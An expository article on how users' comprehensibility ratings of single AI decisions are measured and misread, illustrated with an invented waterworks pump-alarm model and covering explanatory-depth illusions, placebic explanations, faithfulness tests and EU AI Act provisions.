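# Perceived explainability of individual AI decisions and its measurement by comprehensibility ratings

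## What a comprehensibility rating of one AI decision is

Perceived explainability is a user's own judgement of how understandable an AI system's decision is to them. Researchers and developers usually measure it by asking the user, after the system has produced an output, to mark how comprehensible that output was on a five- or seven-point scale. The resulting number is a comprehensibility rating. The practice belongs to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who build them, work with them or are affected by them. Such ratings are easy to collect, but people can easily read too much into them, because a user can find an explanation clear and still misunderstand the system.

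In an invented example, an operator in the control room of a waterworks receives an alarm from a model that monitors the pumps. It warns that the drive-end bearing of pump 4 will probably fail within three days. Beside the alarm, the screen shows three bars, the longest for vibration, a shorter one for bearing temperature and the shortest for motor current. The text underneath reads "vibration well above normal for this load". After the operator sends a fitter to look at the pump, the question "How comprehensible was this alarm to you?" appears, and she answers 6 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

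An *operator* is a person who monitors or controls a technical system, such as a plant, a power grid or a sector of airspace, and acts on the AI's outputs. An *individual decision* is one output of an AI system for one case, such as the alarm, a load forecast or a recommended switching action, whether or not a person can overrule it. The bars and the line of text form a *local explanation*, an account of why the system produced this one output. A *global explanation* would describe the model as a whole, for instance by showing which sensors most influence its outputs across all pumps. The question on the screen is an *item*, a single question or statement in a questionnaire. If the waterworks combined the answers to several items into one score, those items would form a *scale* in the psychological sense, which is different from the row of numbers between 1 and 7.

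The bars may be wrong. Suppose the model raised the alarm because of the motor current, but the software that draws the bars wrongly attributed it to vibration. The explanation would lack *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's output. It would still have *plausibility*, which is how convincing it seems to a person, because the operator knows that worn bearings vibrate. Developers have tests for faithfulness, but she doesn't run them at her desk. She would see the same screen whether or not the bars were right, so she would press 6 either way.

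Her rating of 6 also doesn't show how much she knows about the system. *Objective understanding* is what a user can demonstrate about the system in a task, rather than what she reports about herself. A common task is *forward simulation*, in which a tester shows her the readings from pump 7 and asks whether the model will raise an alarm. The managers of the waterworks probably care most about *appropriate reliance*, which means that she accepts the system's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.

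### Four things the number may be about

The item referred to "this alarm". An operator answering it may be judging the decision, the explanation, the model, or her own understanding, and her answer can differ widely depending on which she judges.

Suppose she had walked past pump 4 at midnight and heard it whine. The decision would make sense to her before she looked at any of the bars, and she would give it a 7. That rating would come from her knowledge of pumps, so it would be just as high if the screen had shown no explanation.

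The bars may get a lower rating. If they are labelled with the raw sensor tags from the plant's database, she has to guess what each one stands for, and the explanation gets a 3 for how well it communicates. Conversely, a clear chart can accompany an alarm for a pump that has been switched off since Tuesday, in which case the explanation is easy to follow but the decision still makes no sense to her.

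She might rate the model a 2, because she does not know whether it compares pump 4 with its own past or with the other pumps, or what it does when a sensor fails. She can learn little about that from one clear alarm.

The operator's confidence that she has understood is a judgement about herself. She may doubt that she has understood a display that looks clear, as a new hire often would, or she may feel sure with little reason. Psychologists have documented such overconfidence outside AI. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2002 study in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people to explain everyday objects with diagrams. The participants systematically overestimated how well they understood the objects. Suppose the operator rates her confidence at 5.

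One person could therefore rate the same alarm 7, 3, 2 and 5. The 6 she actually gave may combine these ratings, or it may mostly reflect the whining pump. An engineer who takes the 6 as praise for the bars will not fix the unreadable sensor tags.

### What authors call it

The literature has no settled vocabulary for this subject. Werz, Borowski and Isenhardt (2024), in *Explainability as a Means for Transparency?*, treat interpretability as a passive property of models simple enough for people to follow their workings directly. They treat explainability as something a developer has to establish, usually by adding explanations afterwards to a model that would otherwise be a black box. By these definitions, a short decision tree is interpretable and the pump model with its bars is explainable.

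Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, distinguish interpretability from explainability differently. They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a model's behaviour in terms that people easily understand, and they note that some authors call this "comprehensibility". Explainability also requires the explanation to be accurate. If the bars attributed the alarm to the wrong sensor, they could still be comprehensible, but the alarm would not be explainable. A user rating alone therefore could not measure explainability in this sense, because the user cannot see whether the explanation is accurate.

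Researchers also use "how" and "why" inconsistently. Paterakis and colleagues connect interpretability with how a model made a decision and explainability with why. Werz and colleagues connect "how" with global explanations and "why" with local ones. An item such as "I understand how the system arrived at this alarm" therefore means different things depending on which usage the researcher follows.

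Users may not make the technical distinction between a single result and the system as a whole. Werz and colleagues held three focus groups with 26 people, half students and half employees, who discussed invented apps for investing money, identifying mushrooms and choosing music. Participants wanted to know how individual results came about in all three apps, but they moved between discussing single results and the whole system. For the investment and mushroom apps, where mistakes can have serious consequences, they kept asking who had built the app and what data it was based on. The moderators never directly asked participants what transparency meant to them, and nobody used a working system, so the study is weak evidence about trained operators. It does suggest that raters may judge an alarm and the model behind it together, even when a questionnaire separates them.

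From here on, *perceived explainability* means only the user's judgement. *Comprehensible* describes how the user experiences a decision or an explanation. It does not imply accuracy, which is covered by *faithfulness*. *Interpretability* appears only where a cited author uses the word. *Understanding* means objective understanding unless it is labelled "felt" or "self-reported".

### Understanding as a set of abilities

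That last choice follows Speith and colleagues, who argue that XAI should define understanding as a set of abilities, mainly because experimenters can test abilities through behaviour but can't test an inner state of grasping something in the same way. They sort the abilities into six clusters and illustrate them with an AI system that ranks job applicants. The clusters apply to the waterworks as follows.

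| Ability | What it amounts to with the bearing alarm |
|---|---|
| Recognising | Reading the output as a warning about the bearing of pump 4, and not about its motor |
| Assessing | Noticing when an alarm is unreasonable, such as one for a pump that is switched off |
| Predicting | Saying in advance whether given readings will set off an alarm |
| Intervening | Knowing which reading would have to change for the alarm to clear, or altering the model itself |
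| Explaining | Telling the fitter what led to the alarm |
| Designing | Specifying, part by part, a system that would do the same job |

The list runs roughly from less to more demanding abilities, with intervening and explaining on the same level. People can have a more demanding ability without having all the less demanding ones. A data scientist who has never seen a pump may be able to explain the alarm but have no idea whether it was appropriate. Not every explanation should be designed to support the most demanding abilities. An operator whose job is to catch bad alarms needs to be good at assessing far more than at designing.

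Krishnan argues, in a 2020 paper that Speith and colleagues answer, that such abilities are a consequence of interpretability rather than what it is. Someone may understand why the alarm sounded but lack the words to tell the fitter. Speith and colleagues grant that abilities may not cover the whole concept, but reply that a conceptualisation only has to be useful. This is a good reply for a control room, because if the job requires the operator to brief the fitter, the waterworks needs that ability, whatever state of mind lies behind it.

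Another objection is that people can display an ability without understanding anything. The operator could parrot the line about vibration, and since the model either raises an alarm or doesn't, she could guess its output correctly half the time. Speith and colleagues answer that such parroting and guessing don't count as explaining and predicting, and that a careful experimenter can detect them by asking people to rephrase the explanation or to predict the output across a range of altered cases.

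Krishnan would also rather drop the word "understanding" and work directly on the goals behind it, such as fairness. Speith and colleagues object that the same gap in people's knowledge of a system often hinders different goals. They add that nobody can say what an explanation contributes to a goal without a separate account of what it does for the reader.

Their demand for robust tests should rule out self-reports, they write, because these "cannot discriminate" between a person's sense of understanding and the abilities that ought to go with it. They are right about measuring understanding. The operator's 6 is still useful as a record of how comprehensible the alarm seemed to her, which can matter regardless of how well she understood it. An operator who finds the alarms baffling may stop reading them, even if she would have done well in a test.

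### Why anyone collects such ratings

Paterakis and colleagues describe an explanation as a bridge between a model and a human. A score computed from the model alone cannot show whether a person understood the explanation, but the user's report is at least some evidence of this.

Ratings are also easy to collect. Pressing a number takes a few seconds and requires no answer key, so the waterworks can attach the question to every alarm. Forward simulation requires fresh cases, a record of the model's decisions on them, and an operator with time to spare, which is unlikely at 02:40. Published questionnaires with many items cover more ground than a single question, but operators are unlikely to fill one in after every alarm.

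Each rating covers one decision, so the ratings show differences between decisions that an annual survey would average out. If the operator gives most alarms a 6 but alarms during pump start-up a 2, the engineers know to examine the start-up alarms first.

Comprehensibility ratings are easy to obtain, which invites misuse. Speith and colleagues, drawing on work by Bordt and others, warn that when a system's maker and user have conflicting interests, the maker may have reason to supply misleading explanations that create a false sense of understanding. A vendor whose contract rewards high comprehensibility ratings would have such a reason.

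### What EU law requires

Several provisions of European Union law call for explanations of AI outputs. None of those discussed here prescribes a comprehensibility rating or any other measurement of how users perceive an explanation.

The main duties in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, concern systems it classes as high-risk. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, providers must design these systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 13 uses the word "comprehensible" to describe the system's instructions for use, not its individual outputs.

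Article 14, on human oversight, is more directly relevant to the operator. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must deliver the system in a form that enables its overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, "correctly interpret" its output, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the machine too readily. These are largely abilities in Speith and colleagues' sense. A self-report cannot show that an interpretation is correct, so the operator's rating of 6 is not evidence that the operator read the bars correctly. Article 14 names no test either, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how one might check.

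Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a right to people affected by a decision, not to operators. The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes it as a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure (point 2), which includes water supply.

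The AI Omnibus, a regulation amending the Act, changed these dates in July 2026. Its recital 40 (EUR-Lex) cites late standards and late national authorities as grounds for delay. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the previous dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Article 86 still applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, as the amended Article 113 shows in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also postponed the rules for classifying them, so it is unclear what anyone can do with the right before December 2027.

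Whether Articles 13 and 14 would apply to the bearing alarm depends on its purpose. Annex III covers safety components in water supply, and a monitor that the waterworks bought only to plan maintenance might not count as one. For AI in machinery, the Omnibus shifts the matter to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to that regulation by August 2028. Aviation has its own rules and guidance.

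On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-203/22 on explanations of single decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR protects personal data, so it would not help the pump operator. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had scored an Austrian customer, called CK in the judgment, as not creditworthy. The central holding, quoted by the law blog datenschutz notizen, is that a person in CK's position may require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, a complex formula or an algorithm would not meet this requirement because it is not concise and intelligible enough.

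"Actually applied" requires an explanation to be faithful, and "intelligible" requires it to be comprehensible. The dispute shows why a court would want both. According to the judgment as reproduced on BAILII, a free case-law database, the referring court in Vienna saw clear indications that the information CK had received was contrary to the facts. It gave her a very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month for a mobile phone contract.

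## What makes a decision seem comprehensible to its user

When the operator at the waterworks reads the alarm for pump 4, she probably compares it with what she expected the pump to do, then looks along the bars for a cause she recognises. If she finds one quickly and the text reads easily, she takes that ease as a sign that she has understood. This sequence combines findings from separate experiments, most of which didn't measure ratings of single AI decisions, and some steps have much better support than others.

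The idea that users look for a cause they recognise has the firmest support. According to Carey's *Cognitive science and science education*, people understand something new by relating it to a schema, a framework of knowledge they already hold. Carey illustrates this with a passage that the psychologists Bransford and Johnson used in 1973, which begins by saying that if the balloons popped, the sound would not carry to the correct floor. The words are ordinary, but a reader who doesn't know what scene they describe understands very little. The operator already has a schema for worn bearings, and a long bar for vibration fits it.

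The cause a user recognises can be a mental state as well as a mechanism. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) raises the possibility that people treat a sufficiently complex system, such as a self-driving car, as an agent with intentions. An operator who tells her colleague that the monitor "is nervous about pump 4" is attributing a mental state to it, and the alarm may make sense to her for that reason alone.

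Social scientists have also established that expectations matter when people explain things to each other. Riveiro and Thill note in *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* (2021) that the explainer often mentions an event that the listener might have expected but that did not happen. It is less certain that users of AI systems check each output against an expectation before they rate it.

The last step, from ease to a sense of understanding, is mostly conjecture. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes that people who overrate their understanding may be answering an easier question than the one the researcher asked. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair a phone with it, and may confuse knowing this with knowing how the parts produce the sound. When the operator is asked on screen how comprehensible the alarm was, she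 may likewise answer an easier question, such as whether she could read the display or whether she knew to send a fitter.

### Agreement with what the user expected

Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, showed participants scenarios in which an automated text classifier behaved either as a user would expect or unexpectedly. One group chose the kind of explanation they wanted from a list, and the other described it in their own words. When the output matched expectations, most participants wanted no explanation. According to a summary of the study, users preferred factual explanations for expected outputs and mechanistic ones for unexpected outputs, although the response format also influenced their preferences.

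Riveiro and Thill asked people what they wanted, not how comprehensible they found each output. It is therefore only an inference, though a reasonable one, that people who want no explanation already find the output comprehensible. Paterakis and colleagues review a similar result about trust, in which moderately detailed explanations raised users' trust when the system had violated their expectations but had little effect when it had met them.

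If comprehensibility ratings behave similarly, decisions that users expected will get nearly the same ratings whether the explanations are good or bad. At a waterworks where nine in ten alarms confirm what the operators already suspect, replacing the bars with a much worse explanation might barely change the average rating.

How comprehensible a decision seems also depends on which outcome the user expected, and users rarely say. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) discusses this problem for *counterfactual explanations*, which describe what would have had to be different for the system to produce another output. When there are only two possible outputs, the explanation has to cover the other one. But a pump monitor might recommend running on, throttling or shutting down. If it recommends running on, explaining why it did not recommend shutting down is little use to an operator who expected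 throttling. *Finding Uncommon Ground* mentions asking users what they expected or trying to predict it, and proposes giving them the piece of information most likely to surprise them. Otherwise, two equally competent operators may rate the same explanation differently because they had different alternatives in mind.

As with the whining pump, an operator's rating of the decision can properly reflect whether it matches her expectations, but her rating of the bars should not. Such a match doesn't protect her when she and the model are both wrong. If the real problem is a loose sensor, but she suspects the bearing and the model also attributes the alarm to it, the alarm will seem perfectly comprehensible to her.

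### Length, detail and format

Many explanation methods were built for engineers. *Comparables XAI* (2026) notes that common techniques for tabular data require users to read graphs, handle numbers and follow logical rules, whereas lay users prefer simpler explanations. It recommends explaining a decision through examples, which people find easy to relate to. However, Paterakis and colleagues report that non-experts found example-based and rule-based explanations persuasive and often relied on the AI more because of them, even when its predictions were wrong.

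Developers are poor judges of what other people will find simple. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers designed explanations of a medical system for patients and nurses. The researchers judged 88% of the solutions likely to be incomprehensible to end users without expertise in machine learning. Many explanations used terms such as "confusion matrix", where clinicians would say "sensitivity" and "specificity". The researchers classed only 7% of the explanations of individual decisions as incomprehensible in themselves or technically incorrect, so wording was a far more common problem than accuracy. These figures reflect the researchers' own judgements, and patients might have judged the explanations more or less harshly.

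Shortening an explanation does not reliably improve what people learn from it. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes one in which a balance between coarse and fine detail gave users a better mental model of how the system makes predictions. In another, users benefited from seeing simplified feedback first and more detail later. People may not need the detail to feel that they understand, however. *The Flatland Fallacy*, an article about how psychologists reason, describes a bias in which simplistic explanations lead people to believe that they truly understand complex phenomena. An explanation could therefore be too short to teach a user much and still earn a high rating.

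It is harder to say whether text, graphics or formulas do best. Small, Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing*, designed a study to find out. They start from models simple enough to present in full, such as

f(x) = 0.7x₁ − 0.3x₂

In one example, a model's output rises by 0.7 for each unit of x₁ and falls by 0.3 for each unit of x₂. The same kind of model can also be explained with a chart of how strongly each input counts, a plot of the boundary between acceptance and refusal, or a sentence telling an applicant that €10,000 more income would have secured the loan. In the proposed study, each participant would see a decision with one explanation, answer questions about it, and then do the same with a second explanation in another form. The explanations come directly from the model, so they cannot misdescribe it. The position paper reports no results, so it does not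 show which format users find most comprehensible.

Its sample questions are still useful because they separately measure comprehension, confidence in one's own understanding, and contentment with the explanation. In one example, the explanation for a refused loan is the applicant's income of €42,000. Participants must then say whether increasing the monthly repayment to €400 would change the decision, and may answer "true", "false", "can't say" or "don't know". Since the explanation never mentions repayments, "can't say" looks like the right answer. Someone could answer "true", feel sure of it, and still agree strongly with the contentment item, "The explanation was easy to interpret", because the sentence itself is easy to interpret.

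With counterfactual explanations, felt and objective understanding seem to rise together. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles* cites experiments in which users who received them were more satisfied than users who received mechanistic explanations, and better at predicting the system. Those experiments mostly used very simple algorithms and highlighted a single alternative. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that people tend to apply the lesson of one counterfactual to cases it may not fit, which can make them overconfident. For example, an operator who learns that one pump's alarm would have cleared at a lower vibration reading may assume that the same reading would clear an alarm on any pump.

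A rating of an explanation should, for the most part, reflect its length and format. An operator who gives a 3 to bars labelled with raw sensor tags has rated them correctly. Ratings go wrong when a short, clean display omits something, because the operator cannot see the omission and so cannot mark the display down for it. Non-experts seem to be aware of this problem. In a study that Paterakis and colleagues cite, non-experts asked to be told whether an explanation was correct and wanted to put their own questions to the system.

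### What the user already knows

The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports that knowledge of the subject and knowledge of AI both affect how people receive explanations, and that experts usually gain more from them. One study in the survey found that AI novices gained less than experts and were more prone to illusory satisfaction, so they could be content with explanations despite learning less from them. Another found that prior exposure to ideas about AI, for instance through the media, influenced how users perceived the system.

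People with different backgrounds may not mean the same thing by an explanation. VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021) reports on research in which participants' experience with AI affected what they thought it meant to explain something. Some participants attributed emotional intelligence to robots that communicated in a more human-like way, despite having no evidence that those robots were making the right decisions.

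General mental capacity may matter less than expected. Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues (2025), in *Working memory and the need for explainable AI*, tested 215 people's working memory, the capacity to hold and use information over a short time. They then asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was to understand an AI system's decisions about skin cancer, car insurance and a social media feed. The researchers had expected people with better working memory to want explanations more, but found no association. Participants cared more about explanations for skin cancer and insurance than for social media, though the effect was small (Kendall's W = 0.112, on a scale from 0 to 1). As with Riveiro and Thill, the ratings measured how much people wanted an explanation, not how comprehensible they found a decision.

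A user's knowledge of pumps is a legitimate influence on her rating, since a decision is always comprehensible to someone in particular, and the waterworks needs alarms that its own operators can follow. But differences in knowledge make comparisons between groups unreliable. If a veteran shift averages 6 and a shift of new hires averages 4, the two shifts may still have seen the same alarms and bars. Illusory satisfaction among novices is closer to a true error, since it raises the ratings of the people who most need a better explanation.

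### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil found in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand how things work. This illusion of explanatory depth is the best-documented reason to distrust people's reports of their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower than at the start.

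People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, or film plots, so general overconfidence does not explain the illusion well. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, later studied it in schoolchildren. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, argues that people have only a rough outline of how things work, fill it in as needed, and rely on others for the rest.

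The second rating is usually thought to be lower because writing exposes the gaps in a person's knowledge of that particular device. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* challenges this with three preregistered studies (the researchers fixed their plans in advance). After trying to explain how a zipper works, people reported knowing less about how snow forms. Trying to explain one thing seems to make people more modest about their knowledge in general. An operator who has to explain one alarm to a supervisor might therefore give lower ratings to every alarm for the rest of the night, however good the explanations are.

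Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion of explanatory depth among users of AI explanations. Their participants, most of whom had no practical knowledge of AI, played private lenders on an invented platform. A model used seven facts about each borrower to predict the risk of default. It combined the votes of 100 decision trees, which makes it too complicated for a person to follow.

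SHAP, a widely used software framework, produced the explanations. It starts from a base value, here the 32% of loans in the data that defaulted, and assigns each fact a number of percentage points, called its Shapley value. The base value and the Shapley values add up to the prediction. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by seven percentage points. The display showed 16 loan requests at a time in a table, with red cells for facts that raised the risk and blue cells for facts that lowered it. A single number per fact is easy to read but doesn't show how the facts interact. For example, dependents might lower the risk for one borrower and hardly matter for another.

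A moderator supervised 40 participants, and another 107 worked alone online. After each stage, they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the individual facts, and a 7 meant they thought they also understood the possible interactions.

| When participants rated themselves | Supervised (mean) | Online (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
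| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had six forward-simulation questions and two that asked participants which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. The supervised group answered 2.85 of the eight correctly on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Both groups had learned only a little. Between exploring the explanations and seeing their results, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group lowered their rating by at least a point.

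As the top row of the table shows, online participants already rated their understanding above 4 when they had seen only a list of predictions. The explanations then added less than half a point, so most of their felt understanding did not come from the explanations. Effort also mattered. Supervised participants explored the display for 9.8 minutes and became less confident as soon as they had to write, whereas online participants spent 3.8 minutes and stayed confident until they saw their scores.

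The drop in ratings may overstate the illusion. Almost anyone who has just seen a poor test score will rate themselves lower, and every participant took the examination, so there was no comparison group that simply rated itself again. The low scores are better evidence of overestimation than the drop in ratings.

Chromik and colleagues list several causes that psychologists have proposed for the illusion. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have just seen. Because they can name a system's parts, they assume they know how the parts work together. They also have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, and little practice giving one. The second cause seems the most relevant to the bearing alarm, since the alarm's bars are in effect a list of named parts.

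But the participants in this experiment were rating the whole model. According to Chromik and colleagues, they understood the justifications for individual cases but had trouble judging how typical those cases were. A 6 for one bearing alarm may therefore be quite accurate about that alarm. The illusion arises when the operator or her manager takes the 6 to mean that she knows how the monitor works. Training in AI may not prevent this, since Chromik and colleagues also cite a study in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took visual explanations at face value.

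### Reasons without information

An explanation can have the form of a reason but contain no useful information. Researchers call such explanations *placebic*. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, trace the idea to experiments that Langer and colleagues published in 1978, in which people accepted less informative excuses when the inconvenience to them was small. Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to AI in 2019 with a system that recommended healthy choices. Real and placebic explanations increased users' trust in the system in the same way.

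Later experiments had mixed results. Nourani and colleagues found that users' confidence differed between meaningful and meaningless heatmaps over pictures, perhaps because users can see when a heatmap marks the wrong part of a picture, while an empty sentence contains no error to notice. Liu found that placebic explanations raised trust when people believed a human had written them, but not when they believed a machine had.

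Shymanski and colleagues tested how such explanations affect learning as well as opinion. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age to claim Social Security, the US public pension. Claiming later brings higher monthly payments but leaves fewer years to collect them. Each participant did ten practice problems and then ten test problems. During practice, one group of 63 saw only the correct answers. A second group also received placebic explanations from an "AI agent", and the third received *actionable* explanations, the researchers' term for explanations that contain new information about how the answer arises. The researchers wrote both kinds themselves.

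For a couple with short life expectancies, the actionable text explained that filing earlier would give them more years of payments. The placebic text said that filing at the optimal ages would get them the most from Social Security, and that benefit amount, age and lifespan "work together" to determine the best time. It was also longer, at 33 words compared with 19.

In the test, where nobody received explanations, the actionable group missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, the placebic group by 3.05 and the group that never received explanations by 2.87. The difference between the actionable and placebic groups was clear (p = 0.0025). According to the abstract, the actionable group significantly outperformed both other groups, but on this measure its lead over the group without explanations could be chance (p = 0.073). That lead was significant for the bonus money participants earned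 (p = 0.036), which was the same for all errors of four years or more.

Satisfaction with the agent, meanwhile, was statistically equivalent in the two groups that had an agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. This is the study's main finding, but two of the three statements behind the satisfaction score are about enjoying the agent and the collaboration with it. A separate score for explanatory power is closer to a comprehensibility rating and includes the statement that the explanations "helped me understand the scenarios better". The actionable explanations scored somewhat higher on this measure, but the experiment established neither a difference (p = 0.091) nor equivalence (p = 0.416). It therefore gives good evidence that people can be equally pleased with empty and informative explanations, but leaves open whether they find them equally comprehensible.

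Participants who made smaller errors also rated the explanations higher for explanatory power (r = −0.32 between error and score). Those who did well may have concluded that the explanations must have helped, whether or not they had learned from them, because participants saw their errors after every test answer and filled in the survey afterwards. Shymanski and colleagues think the ratings followed performance more than the quality of the explanation.

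At the waterworks, a placebic explanation might read "The model raised this alarm because the readings indicate a fault". An operator could fairly rate that sentence 6 for ease of reading, but a 6 for how far it made the alarm understandable would be an error, because it adds no information to the alarm. Langer's results suggest that this error should be smaller when more is at stake. An operator who has to decide whether to shut the pump down has much more reason to notice that the explanation adds nothing than one who only has to acknowledge the alarm.

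## Why a comprehensible explanation may be unfaithful to the model

Unlike a placebic explanation, which adds no information to an alarm, an unfaithful explanation adds false information. Users will rarely notice, because a false reason can be as short, specific and familiar as a true one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness that much later research relies on. An explanation can have one property without the other. Suppose a developer trains a separate component to write a sentence about each decision, using sentences people wrote to justify similar decisions. Its output will sound as if a person wrote it, but nothing in the training ties it to what the model computed.

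Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with an expert's reasons doesn't test faithfulness either, because those reasons show only how the model should have decided. Better decisions by users also don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose display highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the displays that highlighted words and make better decisions, although the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier worked.

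*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for AI systems in general. Under its definitions, an explanation is "meaningful" if its intended recipients understand it, and has "explanation accuracy" if it correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process. The report also separates explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the output itself is right. For example, if a monitor raises a false alarm because a probe is stuck, an accurate explanation would point to that probe's reading and let the operator dismiss the alarm.

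An explanation can be comprehensible without being plausible. For example, "The alarm sounded because today is Tuesday" is easy to follow but hard to believe. A comprehensibility rating may reflect both qualities, but it cannot show whether the model actually uses the day of the week.

### The four combinations

Suppose the bearing alarm for pump 4 sounded mainly because of the bearing's temperature. The display could then take any of four forms.

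| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Comprehensible** | "Bearing temperature far above normal." The operator can check the temperature probe, and reject the alarm if the probe is broken. | "Vibration above normal for this load." She accepts the alarm for a reason the model hardly used, and has no cause to check the probe. |
| **Not comprehensible** | "TE-4107: +1.5; VT-4102: +0.4." She can't decode the sensor tags in time and falls back on her own experience. An engineer could decode them later. | The same tags with the numbers swapped. She ignores them, but an engineer who decodes them later will look in the wrong place. |

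The operator notices when she can't read a display, so her rating can separate the top row from the bottom row, but it can't separate the columns. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In the control room, a wrong reason does little harm if the operator sends a fitter to inspect the whole bearing, but it may do a great deal if she uses it to decide whether to believe the alarm.

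The sentence about vibration may be true of the pump, whose vibration is somewhat above normal. It is false only as an account of why the model raised the alarm, so checking the pump with a vibration meter would confirm the high vibration without revealing the error.

### The alarm in numbers

A very simple alarm model shows how this can happen. It computes

score = 2.0 × vibration + 0.5 × temperature − 1

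and the alarm sounds when the score is above 0. Both readings are on scales where 0 is usual for a healthy pump in mild weather. Pump 4 has a vibration of 0.2 and a temperature of 3.0, so its score is 0.4 + 1.5 − 1 = 0.9, and the alarm sounds.

Setting vibration to 0 leaves a score of 0.5, and the alarm still sounds. Setting temperature to 0 instead gives −0.6 and the alarm stops, so temperature decided this case.

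An explanation naming vibration may still suit the operator better, because she associates bad bearings with vibration. A developer could also choose that explanation by honest mistake. Vibration has four times the weight of temperature in the formula, so "the model is most sensitive to vibration" is a correct global explanation, at least per unit on these scales. But when the software prints it beside an alarm in which vibration was nearly normal, it is wrong as an explanation of that alarm.

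### Removal tests

Setting a reading to 0 and recomputing the score is a simple *removal test*. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that mark the passages supporting their output, define two measures of this kind:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here x is the full input, r is the part the explanation marks as important, and m is the probability the model gives to its original output. If the marked part mattered, removing it should lower the probability a lot, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only the marked part should change the probability little, so the sufficiency score should be low, despite its name.

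The pump model gives a score instead of a probability, but the same subtraction works. For an explanation naming vibration, comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and sufficiency is 0.9 − (−0.6) = 1.5. For one naming temperature, comprehensiveness is 1.5 and sufficiency is 0.4, so the temperature explanation is better on both measures.

DeYoung and colleagues used such tests to compare ways of highlighting the words behind a model's classification of film reviews. One used attention weights, numbers inside the network that control how strongly it draws on each word. Another, LIME, alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. The attention highlights agreed better with passages people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where higher is better). But removing the LIME highlights lowered the model's confidence more, by an average of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for the attention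 highlights and 0.058 for random words. Judging highlights by their resemblance to human reasons would therefore lead to choosing attention, even though LIME does better on the comprehensiveness test. That test may favour LIME a little, since LIME also works by altering inputs.

Removal tests give misleading results when inputs carry overlapping information. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that these tests rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. Suppose the waterworks fits a second temperature probe to the bearing, and the model uses the higher reading. If both probes read 3.0, removing either one leaves the score at 0.9, so each has a comprehensiveness of zero, even though removing both stops the alarm.

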